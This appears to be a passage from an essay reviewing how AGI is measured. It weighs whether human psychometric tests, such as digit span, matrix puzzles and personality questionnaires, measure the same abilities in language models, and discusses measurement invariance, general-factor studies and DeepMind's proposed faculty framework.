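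Other tests give a partial check. Hendrycks and colleagues relate their adaptation task to ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments. In spring 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. By August, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, according to Green Flag Digital's *August 2026* (2026), a round-up of leaderboards. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with about 18% for the better of the two GPT-5 versions that Fourati cites.

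GPT-5's 7 points for reasoning are therefore a poor guide to current models' reasoning. But the ARC results cannot be converted into an AGI Score, because they relate to only the five points out of 100 for induction and adaptation. The adaptation point also depends on the card-sorting test, which a model might pass despite a low score on ARC-AGI-3. Neither ARC test covers long-term memory storage, the ability on which GPT-5 lost the most points.

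## Whether tests of human abilities measure the same thing in machines

Psychologists can treat a score on a working memory test as a sign of that ability because researchers have given such tests to thousands of people and checked how the scores relate to other abilities and to schoolwork. None of that evidence comes from machines. GPT-5 earned both of the AGI paper's points for working memory in text, but it is an open question whether those points mean what the same performance would mean in a person.

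Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop new ones for it. They compare using human tests on AI to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, and a reading of zero would not mean it had died. Olawale Salaudeen, one of the paper's five authors, also signed the AGI paper.

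### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a formal condition for using a test in a new group, called measurement invariance:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

People of equal ability must have the same chance of getting any particular score, whichever group they belong to. Groups may still differ in their average scores if they differ in ability. A mathematics test full of cricket problems would break this condition, because Americans would score lower on it than equally able Britons.

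Researchers usually check the condition with a version of the factor model that includes a starting value:

x = α + λf + e

Here α is the expected score of someone with average ability, and λ, the loading, is how steeply the score rises with ability f. Researchers estimate α and λ in each group and test whether they match. If only the loadings match, the test has metric invariance, but equal scores can still reflect unequal abilities. Comparing a machine with human norms requires α to match as well.

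This check needs many test-takers, because a loading describes how scores vary across a group. Hendrycks and colleagues graded two models, which is too few to estimate any loading. Grading more models would help only partly. Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard derive from very few base models. Researchers also disagree about whether to treat a model as one individual or as a population.

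### The example of digit span

In a digit span test, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it. A typical adult can repeat about seven. The person hears the digits only once, so they have to hold them in memory. A language model can copy the digits when it answers, because its input includes the text of the conversation, up to a limit called the context window.

Suppose, for illustration, that a person's expected span is 7 + 1.2 × ability, with ability in standard deviations from the average. If a model repeats 50 digits, the formula puts its working memory at

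(50 − 7) / 1.2 ≈ 36

standard deviations above the human average, which is absurd. The invariance condition fails too. Take a person and a model whose working memory is average according to other, harder tasks. The person has almost no chance of repeating 20 digits, while the model is almost certain to succeed.

GPT-5's detailed scores also suggest that its working memory for text doesn't reliably predict its working memory for other formats. It earned 2 of 2 points for text, 0 of 2 for sound, 1 of 4 for images and video, and 1 of 2 for tasks that combine them. Weak audio or visual processing could explain some of this gap, since a model can't remember what it didn't perceive.

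The condition can fail in people too. Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, describe two students who reached spans of 68 and 82 digits after about 250 hours of practice. In other research, practice with digits did not improve people's memory for letters. A psychologist who knew about the training would not conclude that the students had extraordinary working memories.

Gignac and Szodorai nevertheless think a context window is conceptually similar to human short-term memory. Both have limited capacity, and language models, like people, seem to recall the beginning and end of a list best. A test with far longer inputs might therefore measure a real capacity in models, but it would need its own scale.

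In Story Recall, a test from the fourth Woodcock-Johnson, people retell a short story immediately and again 40 minutes later. Gignac and Szodorai expected many language models to do well both times. In the AGI paper's test, the question comes in a new session, and GPT-5 got no credit for recalling the story. The delay makes recall hard for a person, whereas a model's result depends on whether the story is still in its input.

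### The case for a broad battery

Hendrycks and colleagues use dozens of tests, which is a good safeguard against any single misleading one. By testing narrow abilities separately, they hope to expose what they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. For example, an AI that looks up facts online may appear to have an excellent memory. In their view, the search hides that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and has nowhere to store new experiences.

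They also treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but usually not sufficient for mastering a task. If a system passed all their tasks, with new wording and no outside help, it would be unlikely to have done so by memorizing answers. Passing would be much better evidence of general ability than a high IQ score.

It is hard to decide what counts as outside help. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, using a strength in language to make up for a weakness in logic. Hendrycks and colleagues ran GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode, which allows this, but ruled out external tools for the memory tasks. They object that some workarounds are inefficient and expensive, but training a model is also inefficient and expensive. A future system might also consist of several programs that are capable only in combination, and an evaluator who switched one off would learn little about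 the whole. Examiners make similar choices for people when they ban calculators, so the rules need not be arbitrary. But they should follow from what the evaluator wants to know.

Whether invariance matters also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If an AGI Score of 100% means only that a system performs as well as a highly proficient adult on the listed tasks, evaluators don't need to show that it uses the same abilities. But Hendrycks and colleagues say they investigate whether AI systems "possess the underlying CHC narrow abilities that humans have", which requires evidence that the tests measure the same abilities in machines as in humans. The limitations they list cover language, culture and weighting, but not this problem. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the same criticism, arguing that standard procedures make a test repeatable but don't establish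 what it measures in a machine.

McGrew put his name to the claim along with 32 other people, so it is weak evidence of how far he personally thinks human tests apply to machines. His distinction between psychometric g and its unknown cause is a reason for caution. If a factor in human scores doesn't show what produces it in people, the same score from a machine shows even less about how the machine works.

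### Achievement or intelligence

Gignac and Szodorai doubt that AI test scores show intelligence, even when the system gets no outside help. They define human intelligence as the maximal capacity to achieve new goals through perception and thought, and artificial intelligence as the same capacity through computation. They classify success on familiar material as achievement or, at a very high level, expertise. In 2024 they concluded that AI systems had shown more achievement and expertise than intelligence.

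Gignac and Szodorai's best evidence concerns matrix puzzles, which the AGI paper uses to test induction. In one study, people took the same 36-item matrix test three times, about 45 days apart, and solved about two more puzzles each time. Later research attributed such gains to better strategies and familiarity with the format, not to better reasoning. AI developers train models on far more puzzles than any person would see. According to a review that Gignac and Szodorai cite, a standard set of 60 was too small for training.

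This is a serious problem for any public test, but it doesn't show that every success comes from familiarity. Conclusions about the systems of 2024 also may not hold for later ones. For example, Claude Opus 5's result on ARC-AGI-3 is some evidence that it can handle new problems.

Gignac and Szodorai also want to redefine AGI as the variance that AI systems' scores on many different tasks have in common. This is analogous to g, which is what general intelligence means in psychology. That meaning doesn't imply any particular level of ability, since researchers have found a general factor in dogs, deer and orangutans as well as people.

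This brings the term into line with psychology, but it measures something different from what the AGI Score measures. A general factor can be found only across a group of systems, so a single system could not show one, however capable it was. A group of weak systems could have a strong general factor if the better ones were consistently better at everything.

### The general factor among language models

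Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for such a factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took 3,862 models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates, and analysed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests. They had sorted the tests into four CHC abilities: fluid reasoning, domain-specific knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge.

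All the tests correlated positively with one another, with an average correlation of 0.73 (roughly 0.45 to 0.50 in people). A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance (40% to 50% in people), and larger models tended to score higher on it (r = 0.54).

The four CHC abilities did not emerge. When Ilić and Gignac fitted a model with g above the four, it gave two of them negative residual variances, which are impossible. They ended up with g and a single narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading. The correlations among three of the tests show part of the problem:

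| Pair of tests | CHC abilities assigned in advance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag and elementary mathematics | Both fluid reasoning | 0.45 |
| HellaSwag and WinoGrande | Fluid reasoning and reading | 0.95 |

HellaSwag requires choosing the most plausible continuation of a scene, and WinoGrande requires choosing the word that completes an ambiguous sentence. In these models, HellaSwag behaved like a reading test.

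This is a reason not to assume that human categories fit machines, but it doesn't refute CHC theory for AI. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their reasoning tests were mediocre. They had no tests of visual processing, short-term memory or processing speed. Knowledge and reading are also hard to separate in people. In a study of 6,701 schoolchildren, the two factors correlated at 0.91.

The general factor itself need not resemble human g, because AI models can acquire one simply by improving over time. Suppose that older models average 30% on both a history test and an arithmetic test, and newer ones average 90% on both. Within each generation, the two scores are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 10 points. If an analyst pools equal numbers of old and new models, the difference between generations contributes a variance of 30² = 900 and the differences within them contribute 10² =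 100. The correlation is then

900 / (900 + 100) = 0.9

even though a model's history score reveals nothing about its arithmetic once its generation is known.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) identifies this as one way a population of models differs from a population of people. Models also share much of their training data, and developers aim for high scores on known benchmarks. To reduce the effect of time, he analysed models from different periods separately. On four benchmarks, the first principal component, his measure of the general factor, accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards.

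Krakauer suggests that the factor weakened as developers began to specialize in reasoning models, though he acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm this. An earlier study of 29 language models on 27 tasks, which Gignac and Szodorai summarize, found three related factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. The factor structure seems to depend heavily on which models and tests researchers include.

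### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that researchers should expect AI abilities to form unfamiliar patterns. They call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it resembles ours in what it does or how it works. AI is "strange" because its design and history are different from ours. It may surpass people at one task and fail at another that seems easier.

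On this view, a high IQ score is informative about people because the skills it tests may go along with other skills in humans. The same score in a machine does not justify inferring that it has those other skills. One absurd mistake also does not show that a machine lacks intelligence. Image classifiers can misidentify a picture after changes too small for a person to see, and some critics conclude that the classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments suggesting that the classifiers are responding consistently to real features that people can't perceive. They add that people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes this as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

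They also reject any single scale of intelligence. Someone could list every kind of task, weight each one and calculate a total, but another list with other weights would be just as defensible. Apes and dolphins would presumably do better on a list that humans hadn't written. The objection applies to the AGI Score's choice of tasks even when a system scores 100% and the weights no longer matter. Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they set out to define human-level AI, for which a human list is appropriate. That justifies the list for their purpose, but they then can't claim that the score measures intelligence in general.

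Chilson and Schwitzgebel are less convincing when they suggest that human abilities are poorly correlated. They rely on Howard Gardner's theory of separate intelligences, but people's scores on different cognitive tests are consistently positively correlated. Their argument about machines doesn't depend on this claim. Ilić and Gignac's results do qualify that argument somewhat, because a language model that beats other models on one text-based test will probably beat them on another. But this only concerns how models rank against each other, and doesn't justify inferring human-level spatial reasoning from a human-level vocabulary score.

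### Direct comparisons of people and models

Most direct checks of whether a test measures the same thing in people and language models use personality questionnaires. These often include statements with opposite meanings, such as "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) summarizes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. The correlation between the two kinds of statement ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models, so models that agreed with one kind tended to agree with the other. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variance in models' answers and 9% to 16% in people's.

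A questionnaire can appear reliable and still fail in this way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a test of three models. Their answers were sometimes consistent by the usual statistic but did not fit the five personality factors found in people.

Results are better when a model imitates particular people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares people with "digital twins", models that receive information about a person and answer on that person's behalf. The personality items grouped together much as they did in people when the model was Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, but not when it was Qwen 3.5 Plus using information from experiments on heuristics and biases. However, similar grouping is the weakest form of invariance and doesn't make the scores comparable.

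None of this applies directly to ability tests, where questions have right answers and agreeing with everything earns no points. The closest evidence comes from attempts to calibrate exams using language models in place of students. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the order of difficulty that questions have for humans, but how well varies widely between subjects and tests. In one example, the typical error was 1.90 on a scale where the items' difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2.

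If models were simply more able than students, every question would be easier for them by the same amount, which would not violate invariance. Changes in the order of difficulty are more worrying, because they suggest that what makes a question hard for a student is not always what makes it hard for a model.

Even a clear failure of invariance would not prove that machines lack an ability. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that the test may be badly suited to a computer, in which case researchers should redesign it before abandoning the concept. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also disable components and see which abilities suffer, which would be unethical in people.

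### Google DeepMind's framework

In March 2026, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, proposed a framework that meets several of these objections. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The list draws on psychology and neuroscience broadly rather than on CHC theory in particular.

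Their procedure addresses Gignac and Szodorai's worry about familiar material by keeping the test questions private. Evaluators would use several formats for each faculty, and an independent party would audit the tasks and results. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would take the same tests, under the same conditions and with the same tools. Each system's profile would show the percentage of those adults it outperforms on each faculty. This compares systems with actual people, which the AGI Score does not do, and avoids combining the ten faculties into an arbitrary total.

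Burnell and colleagues also avoid some of the digit span problem, because they measure what a system does regardless of how it does it. They suspect that the human division between short-term and long-term memory may not apply to AI, so they would test how well a system keeps track of information by whatever means. They would normally evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, some of which Hendrycks and colleagues would call contortions. Burnell and colleagues concede that a system that searches the internet for historical facts is no longer demonstrating its memory, and they leave such cases to be decided test by test.

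The framework does not establish that its tests measure the same abilities in machines as in people. A system could outperform 80% of adults on the memory tasks without having anything like human memory, and the tasks might not predict what else it can do. Burnell and colleagues list the validity of the tests among their sources of uncertainty and call for research on how each faculty relates to performance in real work. They were still developing many of the tests when they published, and their sample profiles describe hypothetical systems.
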